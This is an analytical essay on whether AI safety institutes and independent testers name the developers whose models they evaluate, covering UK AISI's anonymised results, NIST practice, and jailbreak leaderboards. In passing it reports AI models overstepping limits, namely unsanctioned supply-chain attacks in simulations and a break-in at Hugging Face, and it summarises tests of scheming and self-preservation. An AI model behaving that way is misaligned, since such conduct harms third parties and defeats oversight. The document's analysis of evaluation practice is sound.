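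The argument isn't much stronger for the better safeguards of 2025. Suppose an attacker is choosing among five systems. One can be broken in 10 minutes with a publicly known jailbreak, and the other four take seven hours each. Without knowing which is the weak one, the attacker can try each for 10 minutes in random order and will find it after 30 minutes on average. Publishing its name would save about 20 minutes. Publishing a new jailbreak could save much more, but the institute can name the model without publishing the jailbreak.

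Secrecy is more useful while a developer is fixing a flaw than afterward. Security researchers often give a company a deadline, then publish even if the flaw isn't fixed. An institute could do the same, which would justify a delay of weeks or months but not permanent anonymity.

Finally, the AI Security Institute may have worried that readers would make too much of small differences, or that its results were wrong. Some comparisons were uneven because it had used a different attack on each model, and its automated grader was unreliable on partly correct answers. The institute also wrote in the May post that it was still building an external panel to review its future publications. Naming the models would have made any mistake more serious, because it could hurt a company's sales and lead to a public dispute.

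Concern about access and fear of making mistakes fit the timing better than the other motives. Both would have been greatest when the institute was new and would have eased by the time it began naming models. The risks of appearing to endorse a product or of helping attackers applied just as much to the named results of 2026, so they don't easily explain why the policy changed.

### Who saw what in 2024

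Readers saw scores without model names, and each developer also got detailed findings on its own model. Only the institute could compare all five models by name.

A developer that knew its own color would have learned a little about its rivals. Someone who knew only which five models were in the exercise could match them to the colors in 120 ways. A developer that recognized one of its models in the charts would reduce that to 24, and one that recognized two would reduce it to six. Five developers that pooled their findings could identify every model, but competition law and mutual suspicion make this unlikely.

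That October, the AI Security Institute described how it also limited what its own staff could see of pre-release tests. It divided staff into groups with different levels of access, listed the members of each group by name, and shared information only with those who needed it. Staff used one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-release test. Developers might not have received some findings in full, because the institute was still working out how to tell a company about results that affected national security.

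The comparison was therefore least informative to the customers and journalists who could have done the most with it. If the models had been named, a customer could have switched to a safer product, and a journalist could have asked Green's developer for an explanation. Green's developer could tell from the charts that its model had done worst, but it also knew that the public couldn't identify the model.

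### What readers can learn from each form of publication

Since 2024 UK AISI has published results in at least four ways. Each tells readers something different.

| What a reader can do | Colors (May 2024) | Trend lines (December 2025) | Code name (December 2026) | Full names (late 2024 and 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare individual models | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Connect one model's results across tests | Yes | No | Within one report | Yes |
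| Compare developers | No | No | No | Yes |
| Repeat a test on the same model | Only by guessing the model | No | No | Yes, if the model and tasks are available |
| Follow progress over time | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the tests stay the same |

#### Trend lines

In its December 2025 trends report, UK AISI said it meant to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Most of the report's charts use a step line, which shows the best score so far and rises only when a new model beats it.

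For example, suppose five models come out over a year and score 30%, 25%, 45%, 44% and 60%, in that order. The step line shows 30%, then 45%, then 60%, and leaves out the other two models. It looks the same whether one company made all three record-setters or three different companies did. If one company made them, it is well ahead of its rivals, and a government might concentrate on that company. If three companies did, any of several developers could produce the next dangerous model.

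Step lines show clearly how fast the best models are improving, which may matter more to ministers than which company is ahead. They also don't encourage readers to rank two models that differ by one point. But they provide less anonymity than they seem to, because when a chart shows release dates, readers can often guess which model set a record by checking which major models came out at that time.

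UK AISI didn't keep strictly to aggregated results in the report. It compared how long two models from different providers had resisted expert attackers, which effectively compared the developers without naming them. The report credited OpenAI and Anthropic by name for improvements in their safeguards, but left out companies' names when it described weaknesses. One chart about laboratory work also left out what the tasks were and gave only the experts' scores of 42%, 48% and 64%.

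Anonymity also makes it harder to check what the government says about the results. The UK government's press release for the trends report, titled *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the increase in jailbreak time from minutes to hours as a "40-fold improvement" between "model generations", which suggests that safeguards across the industry had become 40 times stronger. But the report compares only two unnamed systems, and if the second came from a company that had always had better safeguards, there may have been no improvement.

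#### A code name

In December 2026, UK AISI used a different kind of label, a code name. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results, says that the newest model tested was code-named DERWENT and that the institute did not disclose its developer. The institute named the other models in the article, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the paper behind the article, describes its evidence as coming from pre-deployment testing. DERWENT may therefore have been an unreleased model, which would make a code name easy to justify. A company has a legitimate interest in keeping an unannounced product secret, and it could have given UK AISI the model on that condition. The label may even be one of the institute's internal code names for a pre-release test, though the institute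 has not said so.

Readers learn from the code name that the institute had access to at least one model whose developer it wouldn't name. They can compare DERWENT with the named models in the same report, but they can't work out its developer by elimination, because each of the three named companies has several models and DERWENT could come from a fourth company.

A code name also has an advantage over a color because it can be temporary. If the institute reveals which model DERWENT was once that model is on sale, readers only have to wait for the name. If the institute never reveals it, the code name has the same effect as the colors.

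#### Full names

When a report names a model, readers can connect the result to what else they know about that model. They can check which version the institute tested, look up the price, and ask whether the developer followed its own safety policy. The developer can also reply, which is fairer to the company than rumors about whose model Green was.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, written after the institute changed its name in February 2025, reported that the institute had published performance tests on two models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. UK AISI and its American counterpart had tested both before release and published joint reports on them in late 2024. By then UK AISI had evaluated 16 models, so about one in eight had a public report that identified it by name.

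### Why some results came to be named

In May 2024, UK AISI withheld the names of five models that anyone could use, so product secrecy would not explain the decision. In November and December it named two models that it had tested before release, but both were on sale by the time the joint reports came out, so naming them revealed no secret products.

The August 2024 agreements with the US institute may explain why the institutes began naming models, since the first two models with named reports came from the companies that signed them, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST, the US institute planned to give both companies feedback in close collaboration with the British institute. A company that has agreed to a joint test, and perhaps to how the institutes will report it, has less reason to object to being named, and the report also shows that it cooperated. This explanation fits the dates,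 but it is a guess because the full terms aren't public.

Consent can't explain every case. Anyone can test an open-weight model, so UK AISI didn't need permission to name GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in its July 2026 study of hacking ability. The study would also have been of little use without names, because companies needed to know which downloadable models attackers might use.

Anthropic had drawn attention to Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability before UK AISI published its results. Readers wanted to know whether that model was as good at hacking as Anthropic said, and they could not have learned this from an anonymous result. They would also have recognised the model even if UK AISI had called it only "a recent model from a major lab".

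The AI Security Institute has also named models when reporting unflattering results. On 28 September 2026 it published a post headlined "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations", which reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had cooperated with the institute's tests for years, so companies evidently don't block every embarrassing result. A comparison with rivals' models, though, could have lost OpenAI more customers.

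If a developer persuaded an institute to drop a report, or to identify its model by a color instead of a name, the public would probably never know, so published results can't show how often this happens. Institutes could reduce this problem without revealing confidential information by publishing yearly counts of the models they tested, the reports they published with names, and the reports that a developer asked them to change or withhold.

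### What anonymity cost

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their most advanced models. The institute's results could have given readers an early way to check those promises, but the institute identified the models only by color. Nobody outside it could tell whether Green's developer was among the 16 or had a published policy against the kind of answers Green gave.

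Anonymity also weakened companies' incentive to improve their safeguards. A company that knows its safeguards are worse than its rivals' can fix them, but that costs money and may annoy customers whose innocent requests the model starts to refuse. Bad publicity would give the company more reason to fix them anyway. The institute could still press the company in private, and in February 2026 Narayan told Parliament that it "actively works with labs to improve safeguards" after finding vulnerabilities. That may work well, but the public has to rely on the government's account of it.

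Whether the public benefited from anonymity is harder to judge, because the companies have not said what they would have done if the institute had named their models. The main finding, that simple jailbreaks worked on every model tested against them, did not depend on names. If the institute could not have published any comparison without anonymity, withholding the names was probably worthwhile. But if it could have named the models without losing access, readers lost a good deal of information for very little benefit.

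The UK government's own reasons for publishing favor more openness. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the government wants to strengthen transparency, build trust and cut through hype. The press release for the same report says that "protection still varies across companies". A company choosing an AI supplier would want to know which developers protect their models less well, but the government didn't identify them.

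Secrecy about the rules creates a similar problem in the United States. Ruberry reports that prominent organizations from the left and the right jointly asked the Trump administration to release its unpublished framework for testing advanced models, and warned that a lack of accountability would damage public trust.

Any case for hiding the 2024 names has also weakened with time. Newer models have overtaken all five, and the old safeguard scores would do little to help attackers or competitors. Researchers could still use the names to check the institute's early methods and to see whether the weaker developers improved. UK AISI could publish the list now. The next time it publishes anonymous results, it could also set a date for releasing the names.

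### How NIST names face-recognition companies

NIST has long published the names of companies whose technology it tests. For more than two decades it has evaluated face-recognition software, which compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person. Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily, and NIST runs them on its own computers with images that the developers don't have. It then publishes each algorithm's error rates next to the developer's name.

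NIST names developers even when the results are unflattering. In December 2019 it published a study of how the accuracy of face recognition varied by race, sex and age, covering 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to wrongly match two different people if they were Black or East Asian than if they were white. Other algorithms did much better. Because the study named the developers, an airport or police force could look up the algorithm it was using. If NIST had labeled the developers with colors instead, buyers would have known that some products had a serious problem but not whether theirs did.

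NIST's face-recognition tests show that a government body can name the companies it tests while keeping its test material secret. NIST also publishes how often each company's software mistakes one face for another, even though this could help an impostor.

But NIST's tests differ from UK AISI's in ways that make naming developers easier. Developers know before they submit an algorithm that NIST will publish the result. Many also want the publicity, because a good score from NIST helps them sell to governments. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic already have more customers than a good score from UK AISI is likely to bring them, and a bad score could do them real harm.

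NIST can insist on naming participants more easily than UK AISI can, partly because it has more of them. If one of 99 developers had refused to take part, NIST would have lost about 1% of its field. An institute that tests models from five leading AI companies would lose a fifth if one refused, and that company might be the one whose models most need testing.

Face recognition is also simpler to test. An algorithm makes two main kinds of mistake, and NIST can count both over millions of photographs. UK AISI's results depend on scaffolds, token budgets and how hard the testers tried, so a named ranking is more likely to be unfair. This is a good reason to publish margins of error and test conditions with the names, but a weaker reason to withhold the names, because replacing them with colors doesn't make an unfair comparison fairer.

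Part of NIST's approach could still work for advanced AI. An institute could set its publication terms before testing, so that developers would have to accept or refuse them without knowing their results.

In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported the launch of the AI Technology Evaluation, NIST's blind-data testing program. NIST could make named publication of results a condition of entry, as it does for face recognition, and would then find out how many leading AI developers are willing to take part.

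## Who else can compare developers

Besides a government institute, there are other possible checks on companies that test their own models. Rival developers can test each other's models, nonprofits and businesses can test any model on sale, and several governments can test the same model together. All three have been tried, and the results help show which parts of the work need a government.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

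In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published their findings at the same time that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards to allow the tests.

| Area | What OpenAI tested | Main result |
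|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model keeps to its standing instructions when a user pushes against them | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Jailbreaking | Whether trained refusals hold under attack | o3 and o4-mini generally did better than Claude |
| Hallucination | Whether a model makes up facts | Claude declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini declined fewer but made up more |
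| Scheming | Whether a model deceives people or works against them | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Anthropic's half used simulated scenarios about misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often. o4-mini did well against OpenAI's jailbreaks but worse in Anthropic's simulations, which is a good argument for letting a second company choose some of the tests.

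OpenAI warned that these were not exact, "apples-to-apples" comparisons, partly because it knew its own models much better. In one instruction test, its staff had found the attack prompts by working against particular models, then replayed them on the others. OpenAI described the examples as targeted at its own models, which gave Claude an advantage. Claude's lead on that test may reflect how the prompts were chosen as much as any difference between the models.

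The hallucination results have a different problem, which is that the ranking can depend on the measure. Suppose that out of 100 questions, one model declines 70, gets 15 right and gets 15 wrong, while a second declines 10, gets 50 right and gets 40 wrong. The first makes fewer errors, but the second gives more than three times as many correct answers. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and each company has a reason to prefer the measure that favors its own model.

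The conflict of interest in such an exchange can work in either direction. A company gains customers if its rival looks unsafe, but it may also go easy on a rival that is about to publish a report on the company's models. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* points out that the two teams praised each other. OpenAI also used its report to promote GPT-5, which it launched after the tests, saying that the new model had improved in areas where Anthropic found weaknesses. Each company chose its own tests, and nobody outside the two companies supervised the exchange, though none of this means that either company misreported a result.

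Relations between competitors can also sour quickly. Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's access to its models in a separate dispute, according to Techzine.

#### Later attempts

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had nearly agreed to test each other's models. That month OpenAI also said it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to create a standards body without government oversight, perhaps by the end of the year. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, which would be even harder to arrange.

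A developer doesn't need an agreement to test rivals' public models. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran the same simulations on models from six companies, including OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and itself, to see which models helped with harmful requests or pursued aims of their own. Anthropic named the models in its results, which cover more companies than most of what the government institutes have published. However, six of the 14 models are Anthropic's own, and Anthropic designed the scenarios.

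### FAR.AI's ranking of four models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a ranking of four companies' safeguards on 29 July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team combined known jailbreaking techniques into 1,500 attacks. A computer assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500. The team tried every attack on each model, using harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

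An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one of these five subjects. Most attacks were never tested on all 72, because the team first screened them on eight requests per subject and dropped those that worked on fewer than four.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
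|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance. An attacker choosing attacks at random would need about 16 attempts on average to break Grok 4.5 (1 / 0.063) and about 56 to break Gemini. If none of 1,000 attacks works, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%, since (1 − 0.003)^1000 is about 5%. Each of the two stronger models would therefore probably take more than 330 attempts on average to break, at least 20 times as many as Grok.

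Attacking the stronger models costs more than 240 times as much as attacking Grok. Some of this difference may come from pricing, because a company that charges more per token makes an attack more expensive without improving its safeguards. The number of attempts therefore better measures how well a developer protected its model, though the dollar cost is more relevant to an attacker with a budget.

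#### How equal the conditions were

FAR.AI describes the test conditions as identical, which is nearly right. The team used the same attacks and requests for every model, but tested Gemini about two weeks before the other three and gave it a lower limit on answer length. It also screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level and the other two at a high one. This probably favored the weaker models, since more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. None of these differences could plausibly explain the result.

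The automated graders are a bigger source of error. Measured against human reviewers' judgments, they missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks but wrongly counted only 2.3% of failures as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The counts are therefore probably too low, and an attack that worked fairly well on one of the stronger models could have gone unrecorded.

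The two zeros also apply only to fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack according to how the target responds, because these cost too much to run at that scale. UK AISI has developed one such method and reported in February 2026 that it produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It is therefore accurate to say that the two stronger models held against every attack in the study, but not that they are secure.

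FAR.AI ran its tests through the companies' ordinary commercial interfaces, with the public safeguards on, so it didn't need early access. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) names no funder for the tests. FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. It then named the companies publicly, including the two that did badly.

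### Businesses that rank models

A security company's ranking is consistent with FAR.AI's. In July, F5 Labs (2026) scored the security of leading models, with results ranging from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. The models' average performance varied much less, from roughly 38% to 53%. F5 sells security products and could benefit from bad news about models' defenses, but that wouldn't explain why some companies' models scored so much higher than others'.

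Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a broader comparison on 1 December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a Safety Index that covers 56 models and combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own. The company tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally without extra filters, which is the kind of access an attacker would have.

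Models score higher on the index for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The weighting can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and answers 95%. If refusals count for two-thirds of the score, B wins by 88 to 83. If they count for 90%, A wins by about 92 to 86.

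Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind the index with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and with support from other companies, some of which build models. These partners helped identify which harms to test first. Companies with a commercial interest in AI therefore helped decide what "safe" means in this index, though that doesn't make the scores wrong. The index leaves out bias and manipulation for now because Artificial Analysis considers the right response to them a matter of judgment.

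### METR and the terms of early access

The nonprofit METR has compared models from several companies for longer than most outside testers, mainly by estimating their time horizons. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to each model, and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model has a 50% chance on a task as long as its horizon. If β is 1, it has a 20% chance on a task four times as long. The horizon is measured in human working time, which has meaning outside the test, so readers can use it to compare an OpenAI model with an Anthropic one. The results still depend on scoring choices, which led METR to widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

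METR relies on donations and takes no funding from leading AI companies, though they have given it access to models and free tokens. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove.

Critics have focused on evaluators' personal ties to developers. METR investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluation groups are too close to the companies. But government institutes recruit from the same small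 field, and UK AISI hired leaders from DeepMind in its first months.

Outside testers' dependence on companies for access may matter more than personal ties. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days with a new model instead of weeks. Testers often had to share a single connection with capped use. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

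Early access can also come with conditions on publication. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, OpenAI's outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews their drafts for proprietary or risky information. OpenAI pays some assessors or subsidizes their computing costs, and says the payment doesn't depend on the findings. An assessor who hopes for more work from a company still has a reason to soften criticism of it.

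*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. This won't necessarily lead to more comparisons between developers, because if each company hires a different group to examine its own model, nobody runs the same test on all the models.

### Several governments testing the same models

The international network of government institutes has run joint exercises since its launch in November 2024. In the first, British, American and Singaporean testers examined one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In a later exercise, participants from several countries put more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third, which AISI announced in July 2025, tested agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaking sensitive information.

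These exercises compared testing methods more than developers. In the language exercise, safeguards held up differently across languages, and automated graders did not always agree with human reviewers. A grader that works well in English may be less reliable in another language, so a model could appear safer there only because the grader missed its harmful answers. In the agent exercise, the participants deliberately focused more on how to run such tests than on which model scored best.

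Knowing how much testers disagree is useful when comparing companies. Suppose three institutes give the same test to two models:

| Institute | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
| Second | 58% | 47% | 11 points |
| Third | 66% | 55% | 11 points |

The institutes' scores for each model differ by up to eight points, but all of them find nearly the same gap between the two models. A's lead is therefore trustworthy when a single institute has tested both. If the second institute had tested only A and the third only B, the measured lead would have been only three points. A network that divides developers among its members would lose much of the benefit of comparison unless every member also tested a few of the same models.

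The network depends on its members for early access to models. The UK and the US have agreed to share access to models. Their joint reports in late 2024 showed that two governments can test an unreleased model together, though each report concentrated on one company's new model.

### Which advantages belong to governments

| | National institute | Rival developers | Independent testers | Several governments |
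|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release access to several rivals | Yes, while companies agree | Not in the 2025 exchange | Some, often briefly | Only through members |
| Versions with safeguards off | If the developer agrees | Partly, in 2025 | If the developer agrees | Only through members |
| Classified knowledge | Yes | No | No | What allies will share |
| Independence from company money | Yes | No | Varies | Yes |
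| Freedom to publish names | Wide in law, less so in practice | Yes, but with a conflict of interest | Wide with customer access | Members may have to agree |
| Independence from national interest | No | Commercial interests matter more | Usually | Partly |

Of the advantages in the table, only classified knowledge is exclusive to governments. It matters most for judging whether a dangerous answer is correct. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but did not directly check whether they were accurate. Suppose two jailbroken models each answer 80% of questions about a chemical weapon, and 70% of the first model's answers are correct but only 10% of the second's. The first answers 56% of the questions correctly and the second 8%, yet they would score the same on a test of compliance. Outside testers can hire specialists to check many such answers, as FAR.AI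 did to check its questions, but they can't check answers against knowledge that a state keeps secret.

Governments have an advantage in getting access to models before release, but other organizations can get it too. A company is unlikely to give an unreleased model to a competitor, so the tester has to be neutral, and METR has shown that a nonprofit can do this testing. A government can also be a less welcome tester than a nonprofit, as UK AISI found when the White House asked companies to hold models back.

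Testers outside government can also get models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some of theirs for each other's tests in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies goes further. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code agree to let qualified independent evaluators assess their models, with some exceptions, and to give them adequate access, which can include versions with the fewest safety measures. If companies keep to this, UK AISI's access will become less unusual.

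Public funding frees an institute from needing companies' money, but donations can do the same for a nonprofit. The AI Security Institute describes third-party testers in general, governmental or not, as independent and free from conflicts of interest. The size of public funding may matter more than the independence it provides, because tests are getting more expensive. Axios reports that a single unpublished software flaw, which a tester might need for a realistic hacking task, can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

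National interest puts governments at a disadvantage, as American officials' use of CAISI's results showed. A nonprofit or its donors may have political views, but it doesn't usually have a national industry to promote. Testing with other governments helps somewhat, especially if they have no leading AI companies of their own.

A national institute is therefore distinctive mostly because it can combine early access to several rival developers' models, access to models with their safeguards off, and secret knowledge, without taking a company's money. That combination matters for deciding whether an unreleased model would help someone build a weapon, but ranking how readily public products answer harmful requests requires almost none of it.

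### Why outsiders can publish more

FAR.AI needed only a customer account to name the two companies with the weakest safeguards. Unlike UK AISI in 2024, it didn't depend on those companies for early access to their next models. Outside testers that don't ask for early access don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement or let a company review their draft.

Outsiders can also publish judgments that would be awkward for a government to make. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and placed Mistral last. A British government report that failed the same companies would cause diplomatic problems with the United States, China and France. The grades reflect reviewers' opinions of each company's practices, so they are much less precise than results from a shared test, but readers can see at once which companies the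 reviewers think are careless.

Developers are more cautious about naming one another when they describe tests run by others. When OpenAI described UK AISI's July incident, it named its own GPT-5.6 Sol but attributed the other models to "another lab".

A tester that promises less and has only customer access gives up early warnings and the chance to test models without safeguards. Outsiders also have reasons to exaggerate, since nonprofits need donors, businesses need customers, and a hundredfold difference in cost attracts more attention than a 20-fold difference in attempts.

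But promises don't always prevent publication. METR has published unflattering findings about companies that gave it access, and UK AISI now names models in many of its reports. FAR.AI has also done testing for developers, so it risked some of those relationships when it published its ranking.

Governments can get some of the freedom outsiders have by funding their work. UK AISI was the main sponsor of the 2025 agent competition and helped judge it, while the private company Gray Swan ran it and awarded $171,800 in prizes. The models were anonymous only during the competition. An institute could fund a yearly ranking of public models in the same way, publish the names at the end, and keep its own staff for tests that need early access or secret knowledge.
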